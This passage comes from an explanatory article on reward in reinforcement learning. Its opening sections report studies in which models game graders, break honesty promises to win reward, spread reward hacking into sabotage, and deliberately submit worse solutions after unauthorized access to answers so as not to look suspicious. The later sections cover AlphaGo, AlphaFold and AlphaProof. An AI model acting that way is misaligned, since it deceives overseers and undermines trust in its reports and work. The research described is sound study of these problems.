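On a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large improvement on the log test is hard to interpret. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for the right reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about the grader.

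In real use, metagaming is much rarer. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. (The two figures come from different models, so they aren't comparable.)

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may not act on what it writes about graders, so Højmark and colleagues tested its actions. They trained two copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then gave both copies the same task. The documents looked like ordinary training text, such as the academic papers, news articles and textbooks that OpenAI mentions in its account of the method. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that both copies do what they were taught the grader rewards.

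The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but some of the claims were implausible, and a capable model might suspect a test. They found that some models did. GPT-5.5, for instance, took a contrast between the grader's wishes and the user's to be a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

In the most striking experiment, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two. This reversal is important, because a model that followed the leadership would break its promise more often under the second set. These are the percentages of about 300 attempts in which the model broke it:

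| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both checkpoints tended to do what they believed the grader rewarded, but the gap grew from 16 percentage points on the early checkpoint to 78 on the late one. The late checkpoint often stated this choice in its reasoning. Without any documents, it broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking on the early checkpoint well below its usual level, probably because they all discussed honesty.

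Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with preferences that have no moral weight, such as whether to use double quotes in code. They tested three such features across 14 coding evaluations, with about 1,800 samples per evaluation. As training went on, the model increasingly favored the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. This control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model had become more responsive to documents in general by late in training.

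The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all of these checkpoints came before safety training, so the numbers don't describe the released o3. They also come from a single training run. vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning.

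Yet reinforcement learning did change how often Olmo's outputs mention that it is being evaluated. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes two 32-billion-weight versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of training with verifiable rewards. These mentions were roughly twice as frequent in the later version. Their rate was around 1% after the initial training on text, rose with training on examples, fell sharply with training on preference comparisons, and rose again with reinforcement learning.

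A model can evidently learn to mention tests more often without learning to obey the grader. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for these results to show why the outcomes differed, though the amount and variety of training are obvious candidates. For now, the o3 study provides strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but little evidence about how often this happens.

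### How reward hacking spreads

Reward hacking is a behavior, while reward-seeking is a motive. A model steering a boat can go in circles for points without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can work honestly throughout training. But rewarding reward hacking seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with versions of it trained to cheat on tests. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted their behavior by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the versions trained to cheat.

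In work that Anthropic reported in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it in environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

An outside replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, built a similar set-up from programming-contest problems, with the cheats deliberately left open. It excluded problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. Excluding these problems should also make the model learn to cheat faster, according to the selection equation. If a cheat always works, its advantage over honest attempts is 0.1 when they succeed 90% of the time and 0.9 when they succeed 10% of the time, so the log-odds of cheating rise nine times as fast in the second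 case.

A plausible explanation for why cheating on code leads to sabotage is that an update strengthens both the specific action, such as "exit the program before the tests run", and whatever more general pattern led to it, such as ignoring what the developers want. The general pattern would then influence tasks unrelated to code.

The effect of training instructions supports this explanation. In **inoculation prompting**, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the misconduct generalises less. The actions and the reward are the same with or without this permission, but a model that has it can cheat while following instructions, so the reward no longer strengthens a habit of defying them. Højmark and colleagues caution that the technique only partly solves the problem and can still have unwanted effects in new situations.

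Heavy reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this kind of spread. OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on the o3 checkpoints and found no misaligned behavior on them. That fits the explanation too, because successful cheating was so rare in o3's training that the reward had little of it to strengthen. (The checkpoints did misbehave on other tests, such as the one with the falsified log.)

Recent models have also shown more complicated motives. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the right answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Fable 5.2 knew that a published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would still reward it. The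 model reasoned that an honest answer would lose out to one that matched the key. The essay also reports that GLM-5.3 avoided cheating partly out of concern that "dishonest hacks could poison training data".

If such reasoning drives what these models do, it complicates the selection equation, which treats a model's behaviour as something the reward acts on from outside. A model that understands training can choose its actions partly to influence which behaviours get strengthened. Examples from one essay can't show how common this is, but the GLM-5.3 case illustrates that a model may think about training without simply pursuing reward.

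### Rewarding good conduct

If cheating can spread beyond the task that rewarded it, good conduct might too. OpenAI tested this in 2026 by rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction from people) in realistic scenarios. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that this produced broad improvements on several alignment benchmarks. OpenAI didn't publish the details of its scenarios or data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own version from open models and environments.

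GPT-OSS-20B went through 100 steps of GRPO training, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step (51,200 attempts in total). The trained model showed more of the beneficial traits in subjects outside the training, did better on alignment benchmarks, and better maintained its good behavior when a prompt told it to play a harmful character. The last result is useful because a model that had only learned to answer typical benchmark questions might be easier to talk out of its good behavior.

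The results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic scenarios weren't good enough for these models, and that newer models have less room to improve. GRPO would make the second problem worse, since it gives no credit when every answer in a group earns the maximum reward.

None of these tests shows which motive the reward strengthened. A truthful model and one that has learned what truthfulness graders look for would both improve on the benchmarks. Researchers could try to distinguish the two motives by training two copies of the model on opposite claims about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did, and checking whether both copies still tell the truth.

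## How much of a narrow system's skill comes from reward and credit

Samyani and Jozdien's reward for good conduct worked well on one model and poorly on two others, so a reward's effect depends heavily on the system being trained. A trained system's skill can also come from earlier training, search, or knowledge that its designers built in. Comparing systems that learned in different ways gives some idea of how much each source contributes.

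### The claim that reward is enough

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need perception to tell dirty plates from clean ones, memory to put them away, and perhaps enough language to ask people to make less mess. It would not need a separate objective for each ability. Course slides from McGill University, where Precup teaches, present the paper as a thought experiment. The usual approach trains perception through object recognition and language through next-word prediction, but according to the slides, researchers then have great difficulty combining these abilities.

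TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the claim is so vague it is almost meaningless, and that the paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to using a single number as the reward, because a weighted sum of several objectives can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4, and one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5. A designer could fix this case by rewarding the lower of the two totals at the end of each episode. But no single number can represent a strict priority, such as safety first with speed only to break ties, if both scores can take any value in a range.

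*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related argument from biology. It accepts that a formula can combine several drives into one number, but argues that some drives work as minimum requirements. These break the independence condition, as the taxi company's limit on accidents does.

Both objections are mainly about general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a game like Go may have one clear objective and that a single reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation. *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects the whole framework as an account of intelligence, but grants that reward maximization has proved powerful in a limited class of applications. That class includes many narrow systems.

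For narrow systems, the bigger problem is that a reward can be enough to define a task without being enough to teach it. Suppose a lock needs 20 correct choices between left and right, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for opening it. This reward fully defines the best policy, but an agent that guesses will need about a million attempts on average to get its first reward. Sutton himself doesn't think current methods learn well, and has called today's deep learning "weak and inefficient" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

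### How little one score tells

Information theory puts a limit on how much a system can learn from a pass-or-fail result. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A yes-or-no result carries the most information on average, 1 bit, when p = 0.5. If success is only 1% likely, a success carries 6.6 bits because it is so surprising. But most results are failures, which carry only 0.014 bits each because they were already likely, so the average is 0.08 bits.

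| Feedback | Most it can carry, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Pass or fail, 50% chance of success | 1 bit |
| Pass or fail, 10% chance | 0.47 bits |
| Pass or fail, 1% chance | 0.08 bits |
| Pass or fail, 0.1% chance | 0.01 bits |
| Image label, 1,000 equally likely classes | 10 bits |
| Expert's choice among 250 equally likely Go moves | 8 bits |

A recorded game of 200 expert moves could therefore carry up to 1,600 bits, compared with 1 bit for the result. The real figure is lower because many expert moves are easy to predict. Bits also differ in usefulness. Most of the information in a written proof concerns wording and the order of steps, while the single bit from a proof checker shows whether the proof is valid.

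DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model in mathematics on about 5.3 million answers, each marked right or wrong. These marks could carry at most one bit each, or about 660 kilobytes in total, roughly the size of a novel as a text file. That is too little to account for all of the model's knowledge of language and mathematics, most of which came from its earlier training on text.

Three things can make up for such sparse feedback. Earlier training can leave the system less to learn and raise its chance of success, so that each result carries more information. Search can work out the consequences of many possible actions before the system commits to one. And if attempts take little time and computation, the system can make millions of them. Newell doubted that "win, lose, or draw" held enough information for learning, which was reasonable in the 1950s, when computers could play few games.

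### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Google DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known test of whether a system needs human examples. The original AlphaGo began with supervised learning on about 30 million positions from human games. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from wins and losses with a form of REINFORCE. This self-play copy beat the supervised copy in more than 80% of games. But the supervised copy worked better inside the full program, which also searched ahead. The developers thought this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. DeepMind used the self-play copy's games to train the network that predicted the winner. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016.

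Its successor learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a program that started with random play and had only the positions of the black and white stones as input. It learned in a loop:

1. The network looks at the board and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the winner.
2. The program explores about 1,600 continuations, favoring moves that the network considers likely and positions that it rates highly.
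3. It picks a move, with a preference for those that the search visited most.
4. After the game, training adjusts the network's probabilities toward the search's visit counts and its predictions toward the actual result.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search visits them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. The training targets are then 25%, 69% and 6%. The second move becomes more likely even if the program loses the game. REINFORCE without a critic would make every move played in a lost game less likely.

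The search therefore does most of the temporal credit assignment. The network learns its move probabilities by supervised learning, with labels from the program's own search. The reward influences that search through predictions of the winner and through any finished games the search reaches. In the first three days, the program played about 4.9 million games, whose results could carry at most 4.9 million bits. With around 200 moves per game, the search produced roughly a billion targets for individual moves. The extra detail in these targets came from the rules of Go and a great deal of computation.

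After those three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes a commentary in which Singh, who later co-wrote *Reward is Enough*, concludes that such systems can do much better than those that rely on human expertise.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol doesn't isolate the effect of training without human games, because DeepMind also changed the network. In separate tests, a more modern network design added over 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and combining the two networks into one added about 600. The final AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, was about 1,450 points stronger than the version that beat Lee. The combined gain from the network changes may not equal the sum of the two, but these changes probably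 account for much of the difference.

Two other comparisons are cleaner, and they show that human examples helped at first but turned out to be unnecessary. DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play program overtook it in strength within 24 hours. The final AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but started from human games and had handmade features.

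AlphaGo Zero still needed search to play at full strength. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, the latter slightly below the rating of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system, although nobody could measure such a large difference directly.

The same approach then worked for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this approach with the strongest chess programs of the time, which relied on scoring formulas that experts had refined over several decades. These games all have exact rules that a computer can simulate, so the program can search ahead and easily play millions of games. TD-Gammon had the same advantage.

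### AlphaFold learned without a reward

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, shows that a narrow system can become extremely skilled without any reward. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained it on structures that laboratories had already worked out. Laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 proteins by then, and each one can take months or years.

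In a 2020 blind test on newly solved protein structures, AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold's main loss compares the predicted position of every atom with its true position, as seen from each amino acid in turn. A protein of 300 amino acids has about 2,400 atoms (without hydrogen), which gives about 720,000 distances. These aren't independent, because they all come from the same 7,200 coordinates, but they still show in detail what is wrong and in which direction. Backpropagation then assigns this error to the weights. AlphaFold doesn't make a sequence of choices with a delayed result, so there is no temporal credit to assign.

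If we called the negative of this loss a reward, every trained network would count as learning from reward, and the claim that reward is enough would be uninformative. The difference matters in practice because, with only one accuracy score per protein, AlphaFold would have had to learn by trial and error which atoms to move.

Labels don't explain all of its skill either. The designers built in knowledge about geometry and evolution, for example by comparing each protein with related sequences from other species. They also had a trained network predict the structures of about 350,000 unsolved proteins, kept the predictions it was confident about, and trained a new network on these along with the real structures, which considerably improved accuracy. Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see how much each mattered. According to *Starting at Go*, a commentary on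 the work, many mechanisms contributed, and their separate effects largely added up to the whole.

### AlphaProof combined everything

AlphaProof, a more recent DeepMind system, does one kind of task, which is proving mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it learned in stages:

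1. A network with 3 billion weights learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people.
3. A language model translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements, many of them variants or mistranslations.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and learned from its successes.

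AlphaProof's reward is −1 for each step of a proof, so shorter proofs have higher returns. If a proof splits into two parts that need 3 and 8 steps, the return is −8 instead of −11, which encourages the system to divide problems evenly. In the key-and-door task, a penalty of 1 per step taught the agent to walk away. This can't happen with AlphaProof, because it never learns from failed attempts.

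AlphaProof's network learns to copy the steps of successful proofs and to predict how many steps remain, and the search uses those predictions to choose where to look next. As in AlphaGo Zero, the reward doesn't multiply the updates. Lean also provides feedback during a proof by rejecting invalid steps and showing what is left to prove. A scheduler favors new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, whose results carry the most information.

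Hubert and colleagues measured the percentage of problems solved with different amounts of computation per problem. The tests used past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for school students, and the Putnam competition, for undergraduates. A TPU is Google's specialized AI chip:

| Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
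| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Extra training on variants of the problem, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| The same, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Searching 360 times as long raised the share of problems solved by another 10 to 12 percentage points. The extra training in the last two rows repeats the reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of easier or related versions of one hard problem. It raised the rates well beyond those from search, but used far more computation.

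AlphaProof's main round of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, while learning from human proofs took about 10. By the end of this training, it could solve about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search, so learning from results added skill that search alone couldn't supply.

The supply of problems probably mattered too. In the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the best solve rates on IMO problems were 75.7% for number theory, 72.6% for algebra and only 20.3% for combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, succeeding on 33.3% of test problems, compared with 76.9% in number theory and 81.3% in algebra. Combinatorics problems may also be harder to prove in Lean.

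At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of extra training on each. People translated the problems into Lean, and where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another model suggested 500 candidate answers. Hubert and colleagues tested the system before any reinforcement learning, and its solve rates kept improving as that training went on. But none of their comparisons removes the earlier training, so they don't show how AlphaProof would have done with reinforcement learning alone.

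Even a full set of such tests wouldn't give a single percentage for reward. AlphaGo Zero couldn't learn which positions were good without game results, and it would be far weaker without search. Because its full strength depends on both, the losses from removing each one separately add up to more than its total skill.

### What removing parts of a reward does to a robot

Removing parts of a reward can show how each part affects what a system learns. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller for a robot that rolls an injured person over. The researchers retrained it several times, removing one reward term at a time, and ran each version 100 times on each of five simulated bodies. Without the penalty for force, the controller scored higher on the remaining terms by pushing much harder. Without the penalty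 for jerky movement, its safety measurements were similar, but it completed the task less often and changed its force suddenly, which could hurt a patient.

Many robots already have some skill before they get any reward. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) first trained a robot arm on demonstrations, then had it practice closing a laptop in a learned simulation. The paper compared rewards for following a planned path, for reaching the final state, and for both. Training raised all three reward scores. The success rate estimated in the simulation also rose at first but later declined, possibly because of errors in the simulation rather than a worse policy. This estimate wasn't a direct measure of how well the real robot performed.

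A system's skill also depends on its hardware. Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, learned to play by reinforcement learning, and TechRadar reports that it won three of five matches against elite players. It also has nine cameras around the court, and Fortune (2026) notes that it measures spin by tracking the logo on the ball. If Ace couldn't detect spin, it couldn't learn to respond to it, whatever the reward.

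### Whether reward creates ability or brings it out

AlphaGo Zero started with random play, so its skill must have come from training. With language models, researchers disagree about how much reward training adds. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared how models did on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems in one try. But when both had tens or hundreds of tries per problem, the original models caught up and usually solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

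An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given try. With one try at each, it solves about 1 problem, but with 256 tries at each, it solves about 92. If training raises its chance to 100% on 60 problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, it solves 60 with either number of tries. Training has made the model far more useful, although it can no longer solve the other 40 problems, which it previously had a chance of solving.

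Counting a problem as solved when any one of hundreds of tries is correct can also exaggerate what the original model could do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the reasoning behind rare successes and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems they checked.

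Later that year, Nvidia researchers reported a different result in a study called ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded every time, while the original model failed however many answers they sampled. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems where it was already strong, training added little or reduced the number it could solve given many tries, as Yue and colleagues had found.

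A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1%, which reinforcement learning can increase. ProRL's results on whole families of puzzles are harder to explain this way, but the model may have already been able to do the individual steps.

In another experiment from 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues controlled what the model knew beforehand. They invented operations on strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught the model what each one did. They then rewarded it for correctly applying two operations in a row. The model learned to do this and could also handle some longer combinations it had never practiced. Rewarding it for single operations didn't have this effect, and neither did training it to imitate correct solutions to the combined problems. The ability to combine operations was new in a meaningful sense, although the model built it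 from parts it already had.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as new. Short training on familiar mathematics seems mostly to make existing solutions more likely. Longer training on unfamiliar tasks can add abilities if the model succeeds often enough to get started.

### Random rewards and memorized problems

Experiments with deliberately useless rewards gave the strongest support to the view that training mostly brings out existing ability. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its improvement on MATH-500:

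| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong answer key | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct formatting only | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from a correct one. Credit unrelated to the answer should cancel out on average and leave the model unchanged. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to the clipping in GRPO, which usually stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20% of its starting value. A rare token reaches that limit after a very small rise, but a token at 90% never reaches it, because its limit would be 108%. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. For this model, that included writing out its reasoning as computer code, which was correlated with correct answers. When they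 removed the clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

The low starting score makes the gains look larger. The model began at about 49% in this experiment, but Zhu and colleagues measured 63.2% for the same model on a similar test before training. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to use a format the test could parse.

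Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems during its earlier training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Qwen's rate fell to zero on problems published after its release. They then created arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Training on these steadily improved the model when the rewards were correct, but not when they were random or wrong.

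The clipping and memorization explanations are compatible, since clipping could strengthen a model's tendency to recall memorized answers. Either way, the gains from random rewards are better evidence about one family of models and a few popular tests than about reinforcement learning in general. A model needs an informative reward to learn something it doesn't already know.

### A small change to the weights

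If reward training mostly adjusts existing abilities, it might need to change the weights only slightly. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models and 10 training methods in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They subtracted each table of weights before training from the same table after training, and kept only the strongest pattern in the difference, called its rank-1 part. This part is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 table it takes about 8,200 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the original model.

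The resulting models recovered over 99% of the improvement, according to the paper's summary. But Cai and colleagues calculate this figure by dividing the new model's accuracy by that of the fully trained one, which overstates how much of the improvement was recovered. In Zhu and colleagues' results for GRPO on MATH, training raised accuracy from 63.2% to 76.3%, so the original model would already score 83% on this measure. With those results, the reported average score of 99.17% would mean recovering about 95% of the gain, which is still remarkable for so small a part of the change. Models trained on examples or by distillation didn't have this property, and their weights had moved 10 to 100 times as far.

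A small change in the weights can still have a large effect on ability. The rank-1 part covers every table in the model, and Yuan and colleagues' experiment suggests that connecting existing skills can produce a new one. The rank-1 result suggests that training repeatedly pushes the weights in much the same direction. To save time, Cai and colleagues trained for a short period, measured the direction and extended it in a straight line. This reached more than 96% of the final accuracy up to 2.5 times as fast. In those runs, the early rewards had already determined most of the direction, and later ones mainly affected how far the weights moved. This may not hold for training as long and varied as ProRL's, because a model that keeps learning new skills would probably have to change direction.
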